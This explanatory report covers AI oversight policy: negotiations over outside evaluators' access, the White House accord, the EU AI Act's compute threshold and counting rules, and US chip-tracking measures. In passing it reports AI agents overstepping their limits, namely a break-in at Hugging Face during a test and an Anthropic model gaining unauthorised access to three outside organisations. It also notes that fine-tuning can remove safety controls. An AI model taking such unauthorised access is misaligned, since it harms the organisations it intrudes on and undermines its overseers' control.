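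The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and AVERI, responded with conditions in a letter published on 18 September, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). The forum wanted evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and offices as a company's own assessors, as well as access to the board. Evaluators also had to be free to publish and safe from retaliation, and each company had to admit several evaluators with different specialities and points of view. Dozens of people signed the letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

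Private negotiations went less smoothly. In October two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to a rival. Proposals under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at a second at the same time. That ban would protect secrets but further limit the supply of evaluators, who are already scarce.

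The trade-secret argument has some merit. A description of how a developer trains its models could save a competitor months of work, and both companies were considering selling shares to the public at very high valuations. But as another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters, the information companies most want to protect often overlaps with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. A company that alone decides what counts as a secret can therefore remove the evidence for an unwelcome finding, even if it leaves the finding in.

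Both companies disputed parts of this account, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It reserves the right to review and approve a new firm's reports until that firm knows Anthropic's models better. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. It said that it usually removes confidential details and that evaluators may say when it has made large cuts. METR's August report fits that description. The two anonymous sources said the companies had demanded strict control until at least 5 October, and one said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. The positions were still changing, so it isn't clear what the final contracts allow.

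Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, named in September, was Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture. If Faculty counts as a new firm, Anthropic has the right to approve its reports, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise.

Experts quoted by Reuters worried that, without agreed standards or legislation, evaluators would be at the mercy of the companies. The fear is that an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access, and perhaps for the next contract, will soften its criticism. METR addressed this in its Hugging Face report. It does not take payment from developers for such assessments, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. It acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that the researchers knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future,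 which affected some drafting and redaction decisions. METR still stood by its substantive claims and argued that the investigation had set a strong precedent.

The reply is candid and largely concedes the critics' point. METR had a good reason to be tactful, since a company that regrets one investigation can refuse the next. In September, for example, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A legal right of access would remove much of the pressure on evaluators to stay on good terms with developers, and some of the 2026 bills in Congress would make audits compulsory.

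### The White House accord

In the meantime, the American developers SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord, a promise to the president, on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed it. Stan reported that the accord contained four commitments and no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and agreed on a schedule.

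| What each company agreed to do | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have an independent board committee meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

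The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That description fits the Hugging Face break-in fairly well, but it covers much less than the four groups of risk that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine. For example, it leaves out a user who asks a model for help with a weapon. The board review is a weaker commitment than the other items, because the companies will only "aim" to hold the meeting by the end of January.

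*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the accord carries no penalties for missing a date. The accord also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December, however little the contract allows the auditor to see.

The auditor's task is to "monitor model safety", which could mean anything from running a few automated tests to working permanently inside the company. The published commitments don't settle which models an audit covers, whether it includes models used only internally, or how much access the auditor gets. They set no qualifications for auditors and no rules on who pays them. They also leave open whether the auditor may publish its findings or must report them to the government, and what a company must do if the auditor finds a model unsafe.

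## The European Union's compute threshold for AI models

Unlike the White House accord, the European Union's AI Act specifies which models its rules cover by using a compute threshold. When a developer uses more than 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) to train a general-purpose model, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and gives the developer extra duties. The Act became law in August 2024, and the duties took effect a year later. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive branch, has also had the power to enforce them through its AI Office. The threshold has therefore already overcome the political and legal obstacles to its adoption. The remaining obstacles are mostly technical and concern how to count the compute and whether the count still identifies the models that deserve attention.

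### Duties above the line

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that comes with the most advanced models and could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. A model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This is hard to establish, especially before the model exists, so the Act uses training compute as a stand-in. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

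The developer (a "provider" in the Act) must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies book computing power long before a large training run, so they can usually tell in advance. The European Commission tells them in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) to estimate the compute before the run starts and to report it to two significant figures, along with the method. A company that expects to stay below the threshold must keep counting, because later training can take the model over it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act definitively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

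Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* page sets out four further duties for models with systemic risk:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay
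- protect the model and its hardware against intruders

Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the ordinary duties, but the exemption does not apply to models above the compute threshold. Most of the companies covered by the rules have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. Companies may use their own methods instead, but the Commission warns that those that do may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

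A developer can contest the label when it notifies the Commission. It has to show, for example with benchmark results, that the model is not among the most advanced. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't argue that its safeguards have made the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none. The standard for "most advanced" rises as the field progresses, so a company whose model is only slightly above 10^25 FLOP should find it easier to win this argument each year.

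The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include the number of parameters, the data set and the training compute, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* page. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission gave three other reasons why a smaller model might pose such a risk: its reach, its scalability and its scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. After a designation, the developer must wait six months to request a reassessment and must give new reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page.

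Finally, the Commission can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under a power granted by the legislature. The Act requires it to do so when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art. Adopting a delegated act is much quicker than amending the Act.

### Estimating training compute

For many language models, one short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

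C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter. Two models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, fall on opposite sides of the EU's threshold.

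| Model | N | D | 6ND | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Almost four times the threshold |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | A third of the threshold |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. It is a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through only part of the network, so it uses only 37 billion parameters for any one token. Putting all 671 billion into the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model far above the threshold. The Commission offers the formula only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token.

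The other method starts from the hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, by their top speed, and by the share of that speed they reached in practice. One of the Commission's examples is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours. The chips could perform 300 trillion operations a second, and the Commission assumed that they ran at half that speed:

200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

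This method works for any design of model, and an inspector could compare the result with a data centre's records.

The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A company could therefore estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, and never notify the Commission. This margin matters for developers who aim to finish just below the threshold, but not for Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-V3, which are both far from it.

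### Deciding what to count

The formula describes a single training run on a fixed body of text, but developers now do much more than that. Pistillo and colleagues (2025) note in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute and that most estimates cover only the final large run. The Commission's general rule is broader, saying that developers should count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and the guidelines also address particular cases.

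Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. If the data is private, the developer must count the compute used to generate it, including any data it discarded. Suppose a company uses a dense model with 400 billion parameters to write 10 trillion tokens and keeps the best tenth. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the total is 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is four-fifths of the threshold before the company trains on any of the data. If the synthetic data is publicly accessible, the compute doesn't count, because nobody can reliably tell such data from other public text. Two identical models can therefore have different totals if only one company published its data.

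Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. A model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts its parameters according to how well each attempt scored. Under the general rule, the compute for both the attempts and the adjustments should count, but 6ND doesn't capture it well because the model may generate a lot of text for each adjustment. The developer may leave out the compute used to train the separate "reward model" that scores the attempts, even though the main model could not have improved without it.

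Developers can also merge models by combining their parameters. Merging takes hardly any computation, but the Commission adds up the training compute of all the original models. Merging two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would give a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. The Commission also counts an old model's training compute when a developer uses its parameters as the starting point for a new model.

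The list of exclusions is fairly sensible. Developers do not have to count compute used for failed experiments or safety tests. Counting safety tests would have given companies near the threshold a reason to run fewer of them.

A company that modifies another company's finished model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the threshold for a new model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. A company that exceeds the cutoff when modifying a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties.

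The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach its limit. It made the limit relative because the compute needed for a given change grows with the size of the model. But some dangerous changes take little compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) can remove a model's safety controls. Someone who did this to an open model would normally use far less than a third of the original compute and so would not become its provider.

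### Why compute is becoming a worse proxy

DeepSeek-V3 was trained with less than a tenth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, yet it did better on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report. The EU's threshold covered the Llama model but not DeepSeek-V3, so it did not separate the two by ability.

Better algorithms explain part of the gap. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that improvements in language model algorithms are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. The Act became law in August 2024, so at that rate three doublings would have occurred by November 2026. A developer could then achieve with about 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP what took 10^25 FLOP when the Act became law.

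The compute threshold can miss a small model that matches the best models of 2024. How much this matters depends on which danger the threshold is meant to address. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, and such a model is not among them in 2026, so under that definition the threshold correctly excludes it. But if the best models of 2024 could already help someone make a weapon, a cheaper model with the same ability is just as dangerous two years later, and more people can afford it.

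Distillation widens the gap further. A developer uses a large model's answers to train a smaller one, which acquires some of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. The Commission lets the developer leave out the compute used to train the large model. Counting it would have been odd, since even a tiny model's total would then include all of the large model's compute, but leaving it out means that a distilled model's total can greatly understate its ability.

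The threshold also doesn't count compute used after training. A model can often answer a hard question better if it reasons at length or makes many attempts and picks the best. In Ansari's example, a capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that uses much more compute per answer. The figures are illustrative, but a gap that large can put two models with the same ability on opposite sides of the EU's threshold. Scaffolding can also reduce the training compute needed for a given ability.

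Ansari also cites Pistillo and Villalobos's list of four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and spending more compute on each answer. The Commission's counting rules handle reuse and expansion reasonably well, because they include the compute used to train the old parameters. They can't account for extra compute spent on each answer, because it involves no additional training.

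### The argument over a first filter

Defenders of thresholds concede most of these points. Pistillo and colleagues call compute an imprecise guide to how harmful a model may be. They want a threshold to trigger closer scrutiny, and they want a way to update it. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler similarly recommend compute as an initial filter and advise against using it alone to decide which precautions a developer must take.

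Their strongest argument is that a developer knows its compute in advance. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that people often discover what a model can do only after training or even after release. By then somebody may have stolen or misused it. Capabilities can also appear abruptly. Pistillo and colleagues describe how early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, while versions trained with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP or more clearly could. (Some researchers think such jumps result from how the tests are scored.)

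A threshold also exempts almost everyone else, including universities and small companies, because training at this scale costs millions of dollars. They can use multiplication to check whether the rule applies to them, whereas New York employers had to interpret the words "substantially assist or replace".

According to Ansari's summary, computer scientist Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and that thresholds overlook what happens when people use a model. If so, changing the threshold won't help much, because no single number would separate the risky models from the rest for long.

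Hooker's criticism is most damaging to a rule that relies on compute alone. The EU's rule also lets developers argue that a model above the threshold should not be covered, and lets the Commission designate smaller models. Both provisions require officials to judge individual models, which is the slow, skilled work that the threshold was supposed to avoid. Designation is more demanding because the Commission has to notice the model first, and the developer has no duty to notify it. Ansari's conclusion that thresholds are necessary but not sufficient seems about right for the EU.

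### How many models are above the line

The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Outside researchers have to estimate training compute because many companies no longer disclose the size of their models or training data. The research institute Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025 (*Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4*). That count is nearly 18 months old, and the total is certainly higher now.

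Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), forecast with 90% confidence that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. They expected each year to add more models than the one before, because the threshold is fixed while training runs grow. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that compute for leading models grew four to five times a year up to May 2024. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the threshold is just below the compute used for the best model of early 2023.

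Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold, which would cover any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year, a workload a regulator could plan for. But a developer couldn't be sure whether its model was covered without knowing how much compute its rivals had used. A higher fixed threshold, like the 10^26 in some American laws, would reduce the caseload for a few years before it grew again.

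### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office spent the first year in talks with companies, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues". *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as the European Commission's first choice, even now that it has stronger tools. The Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model to test it, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn or recalled.

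Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion, far more than New York can impose. The Commission can fine companies for breaking the underlying rules, withholding information or refusing access, according to its *Article 101* page. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase these fines. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, including Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3.

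The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, left this part of the Act largely unchanged. The official text marks no Omnibus changes to the threshold, the notification procedure or the fines. The package did postpone the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category based on a system's use, to December 2027 and August 2028, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported.

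The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties. The requests went to more than 30 companies, and the Commission confirmed them publicly on 1 September, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some concerned the safety and security of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and went particularly to companies that had stayed out of the voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training data.

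The unit that exercises the new powers had 36 staff when those powers took effect, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is about one person for each company that received a request, and some of those companies release several models a year. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened separate channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models. Developers above the compute threshold have to identify themselves, so the AI Office, unlike New York's regulator, doesn't depend on complaints to learn whom it regulates.

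The Hugging Face break-in showed the limits of that advantage. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman told companies to get their models under control and said the EU could recall a model "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

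In October the Commission disclosed that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links the requests to the Hugging Face incident and to a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

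Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, and OpenAI's agents were undergoing a test. But the Commission's guidelines treat a model as the same model from the start of its main training run onwards, and they include serious cyberattacks related to a model among the incidents that a developer must report. If the narrower reading prevails, a model far above 10^25 FLOP could fall outside the Act during the months when its developer is testing it.

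## American attempts to track AI chips and cloud customers

The European Union learns how much compute a developer has used mainly from the developer. The United States has also tried to get this information from chip makers and from cloud companies that rent out chips. Computing power is hard to hide. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, and that governments can restrict who gets advanced chips.

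### Three measures from the Biden years

President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, noted that the requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers to secure the nation's defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, proposed detailed rules. Developers and owners of large computing clusters would have had to report every quarter on their plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The rules covered clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second and had fast enough links between machines.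 At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. BIS had stopped taking comments on its proposal three months earlier, and FR Tracker, a site that follows federal rule-making, still listed the rule as proposed in early 2026. A 2026 executive order revived some of the old order's tasks, but the oversight it sets up is voluntary and does not include licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

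The second measure concerned cloud customers. According to Biden's message to Congress, *House Document 118-75*, the 2023 order called for record-keeping and reporting on foreigners who use American cloud services, including those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule to put this into practice.

The rule does not seem to have taken effect. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced a Cloud Security Act to close what they called a major loophole in export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips but do not adequately cover renting them. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that the bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Congress would have little reason to permit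 voluntary reports if a mandatory rule were already in force.

Cloud companies could check what customers are doing without much difficulty. They already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. In the studies that Ansari reviews, software could tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy using signs such as power consumption and network traffic, although nobody had systematically tested it on customers trying to disguise their work. A provider could also count a customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at a set fraction of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Coordination is the weak point, because a customer turned away by one provider can go to another, perhaps in another country. A company with its own data centre has no provider to report it.

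The third measure, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, came out in January 2025, in the last week of Biden's presidency. It extended chip export licensing worldwide, set up separate routes for different countries and data centres, and added controls on the weights of some unpublished models. Companies had until 15 May to meet its main requirements. On 13 May the Commerce Department told its enforcement staff not to apply them and promised a formal repeal, according to BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*.

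A draft replacement went to the White House for review in February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that it would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, and an official described the discussions as preliminary. The government's list of planned rules, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), shows that BIS also meant to rescind parts of the 2025 framework. The withdrawal therefore seems to have left the framework legally in effect but unenforced. Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which date from October 2022, remained.

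All three measures came from the executive branch, so a new administration could drop them without a vote in Congress. None of them failed because companies couldn't comply.

### How a chip can show where it is

A licence to export a chip depends on where the chip is going, but the seller may have no way of knowing where it is a year later. Location verification would let the chip itself supply evidence. The method that Ansari describes measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

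1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the answer back.
3. The server checks the signature and records how long the exchange took.
4. Other landmarks do the same, which narrows down the area where the chip could be.

The signature shows which chip answered, and the fresh random number shows that the answer is new. The delay sets a limit on distance, because no signal travels faster than light:

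maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose a company says its chip is in Singapore, and a landmark there gets an answer 4 milliseconds after sending a request. The chip is then at most 600 kilometres away and can't be in China. If the answer takes 40 milliseconds, the limit is 6,000 kilometres, an area that includes both Singapore and most of China. The chip might still be in Singapore, since cables, routers and processing on the chip all add delay. Only a quick answer can prove that a chip is near a landmark, so the landmarks need to be close to where buyers say they keep their chips.

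Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has keys fused into it at the factory and a protected area that could sign such messages without the secret key leaving the chip. The verifier needs only a reliable list of the matching public keys, most obviously from the manufacturer. Either the manufacturer or a government could run the landmarks, though a foreign buyer would probably mind more if a government ran them.

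The owner controls the building, the power and the network connection, so it can stop a chip from answering a location check. A chip that doesn't answer may have gone to China, but it may also be under repair or on a network kept off the internet for security. The rule has to say what happens in these cases. An inspector could visit, or the seller could stop supplying that customer. The harshest response is "region locking", in which a chip stops working if it can't verify its location.

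Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmarks would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. But the method locates only the chip, and a customer in another country can use a chip over the internet while it stays in its licensed location. Location checks would therefore not replace a know-your-customer rule.

### The Chip Security Act

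Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require checks on where exported AI chips end up. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is more flexible than the debate about it suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be software, hardware, or a periodic audit at the buyer's site. The requirement would cover only "techniques that are feasible and appropriate" when the law is enacted.

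Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic inspections give dishonest buyers time to prepare, and wants inspections to be random, as in nuclear agreements. The objection is sound, though the department could presumably address it in its rules. More importantly, the wording would let the department satisfy the law without requiring any chip to report its location.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's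 Doubts* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account isn't neutral, but it fits the published engineering work better than the association's statement.

The industry also worries about losing exports. Three security firms, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, argued in a letter to congressional leaders that reliable checks would instead speed up export approvals and open new markets. The firms develop location technology and acknowledged that they would profit from the bill, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report. Neither side has much evidence, because no country has yet required such checks on a large scale.

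The bill has moved through Congress with two others. The AI Overwatch Act would stop chipmakers from selling chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and certain other countries for at least 18 months. The government already approves some sales to China of the H200, which is from the generation before Blackwell (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Match Act targets chipmaking equipment, such as the machines built by the Dutch company ASML. When Congress moved in July to attach all three bills to the annual defence bill, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

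Attaching the three bills to the annual defence bill improves their chances, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it does not guarantee that they will become law. In 2025 a lobbying campaign led by Nvidia and supported by the White House got a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from that year's bill. This time the last approval needed was from Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, who first signalled support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The same week, senators from both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether the company had complied with export law. By 9 December all three bills were in the House's final version of the defence bill, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to The Business Times'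 *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

### Twenty hardware mechanisms

Ansari rates the technical readiness of 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI hardware, including location checks. The table gives examples of all three types.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud companies' records; inspections of data centres; export controls |
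| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Customer identity checks; location checks by software; a register of chips |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | Counting operations on the chip; proof of how a model was trained; built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | An idea with no clear way to build it | Locks that need several governments' approval before a training run |

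Ansari's summary table lists eight mechanisms as deployable now, and the text adds part of a ninth, controls on chipmaking equipment and factories. Only four of the nine are deployable without qualification: cloud records, physical inspections, a cloud company's power to refuse a customer, and export controls. The rest work only in part. Electricity use, for example, can reveal a large data centre but can't by itself distinguish AI training from climate modelling.

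Ansari alone assigned the ratings, based on published work, and chose the lower rating where sources disagreed. Chip makers or intelligence agencies may be further ahead than their publications show.

The least mature mechanisms are mostly the ones that international treaties would need. A government can require its own companies to open their records, but a rival state will not trust that government's report of how much compute it has used. One proposal is a tamper-resistant meter on each chip that counts operations. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and they are not secure enough to settle a dispute between governments. Another proposal is proof of training, in which the developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals and an inspector repeats parts of the run to check that they match. Nobody has yet made this both secure and efficient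 enough for the largest models.

Ansari names several proposals that depend on technology of this kind, including Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a global "pause button" proposed by Ramiah and colleagues, with caps on the number of operations a chip may perform. Ansari also includes the treaty proposed by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, but the criticism fits it less well. The treaty would rely heavily on audits of models, security and company governance, which need no new chips, though it would also need a way to find out who has crossed its compute threshold.

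The low thresholds in treaty proposals make verification harder still. Scholefield and colleagues list proposals with thresholds starting at 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, all below the 10^26 in Biden's order. The lowest is a twentieth of the compute at which early versions of GPT-3 began to do arithmetic. One proposal would ban training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have ruled out Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. A low threshold leaves a wider margin of safety, but inspectors would have to find many more training runs, and small runs are much easier to miss.

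On-chip mechanisms may also come too late. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began in April 2026, enough chips would be in use between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari guesses that the few countries that now dominate advanced chipmaking could lose their leverage between 2032 and 2036, as other countries build factories and developers learn to train models across scattered machines. These dates are rough, but they support the advice to fund the research now and not to pass laws that assume it has already succeeded.

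### What American law allows

Export-control law applies when someone sends a product abroad, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. A Chinese company that rents chips in a third country does none of these. The 2023 order addressed this gap with emergency powers over foreign cyberattacks. Those powers justified duties concerning foreign customers, but not duties concerning American developers who train models at home.

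The Defense Production Act applies to American companies, but it is unclear whether it can support a permanent reporting duty. According to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the 2024 proposal rested mainly on that law and on Biden's order, and would have extended the department's existing surveys of defence industries. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that national defence depends on AI systems being reliable, resistant to cyberattack and hard for adversaries to misuse. That is a good reason to survey an industry that the armed forces use, but a weaker basis for open-ended quarterly reports meant partly to protect the general public. Trump revoked the order before any court had ruled on the question, and Congress could settle it by writing the duty into a statute.

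Monitoring also raises objections under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to have a neutral official review the demand first. A law that gave officials instant access to cloud customers' records could fail for the same reason, so it would be safer to let the cloud company contest a demand before complying.

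The law on access to the chip itself is less settled. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) compares such access to the FBI's attempt in 2016 to make Apple unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple challenged the demand, but the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before the court heard the case. The court therefore never decided whether the government can force a company to open its own security system. The paper advises collecting as little information as possible, such as whether a training run has passed a threshold, and leaving the training data alone.

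The First Amendment, which protects speech, is probably a smaller obstacle to reporting, since companies already file confidential facts with tax and financial regulators. Controls on model weights are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. In Junger v. Daley (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code. People can't read weights as they read code, so a court might treat weights differently. The 2025 framework's controls on weights could have tested this if the government had enforced them.

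### Why other countries matter

The evidence of smuggling has grown. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik. The Business Times reported that prosecutors are also looking into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, took part in efforts to smuggle Nvidia products to China, which Megaspeed denies. These are allegations, and prosecutions cover only the cases that officials found. Belfield, writing before the 2026 charges, reported that smuggling was relatively small according to most assessments. A single alleged case of $2.5 billion makes those assessments harder to accept, though it doesn't show what share of chips is smuggled.

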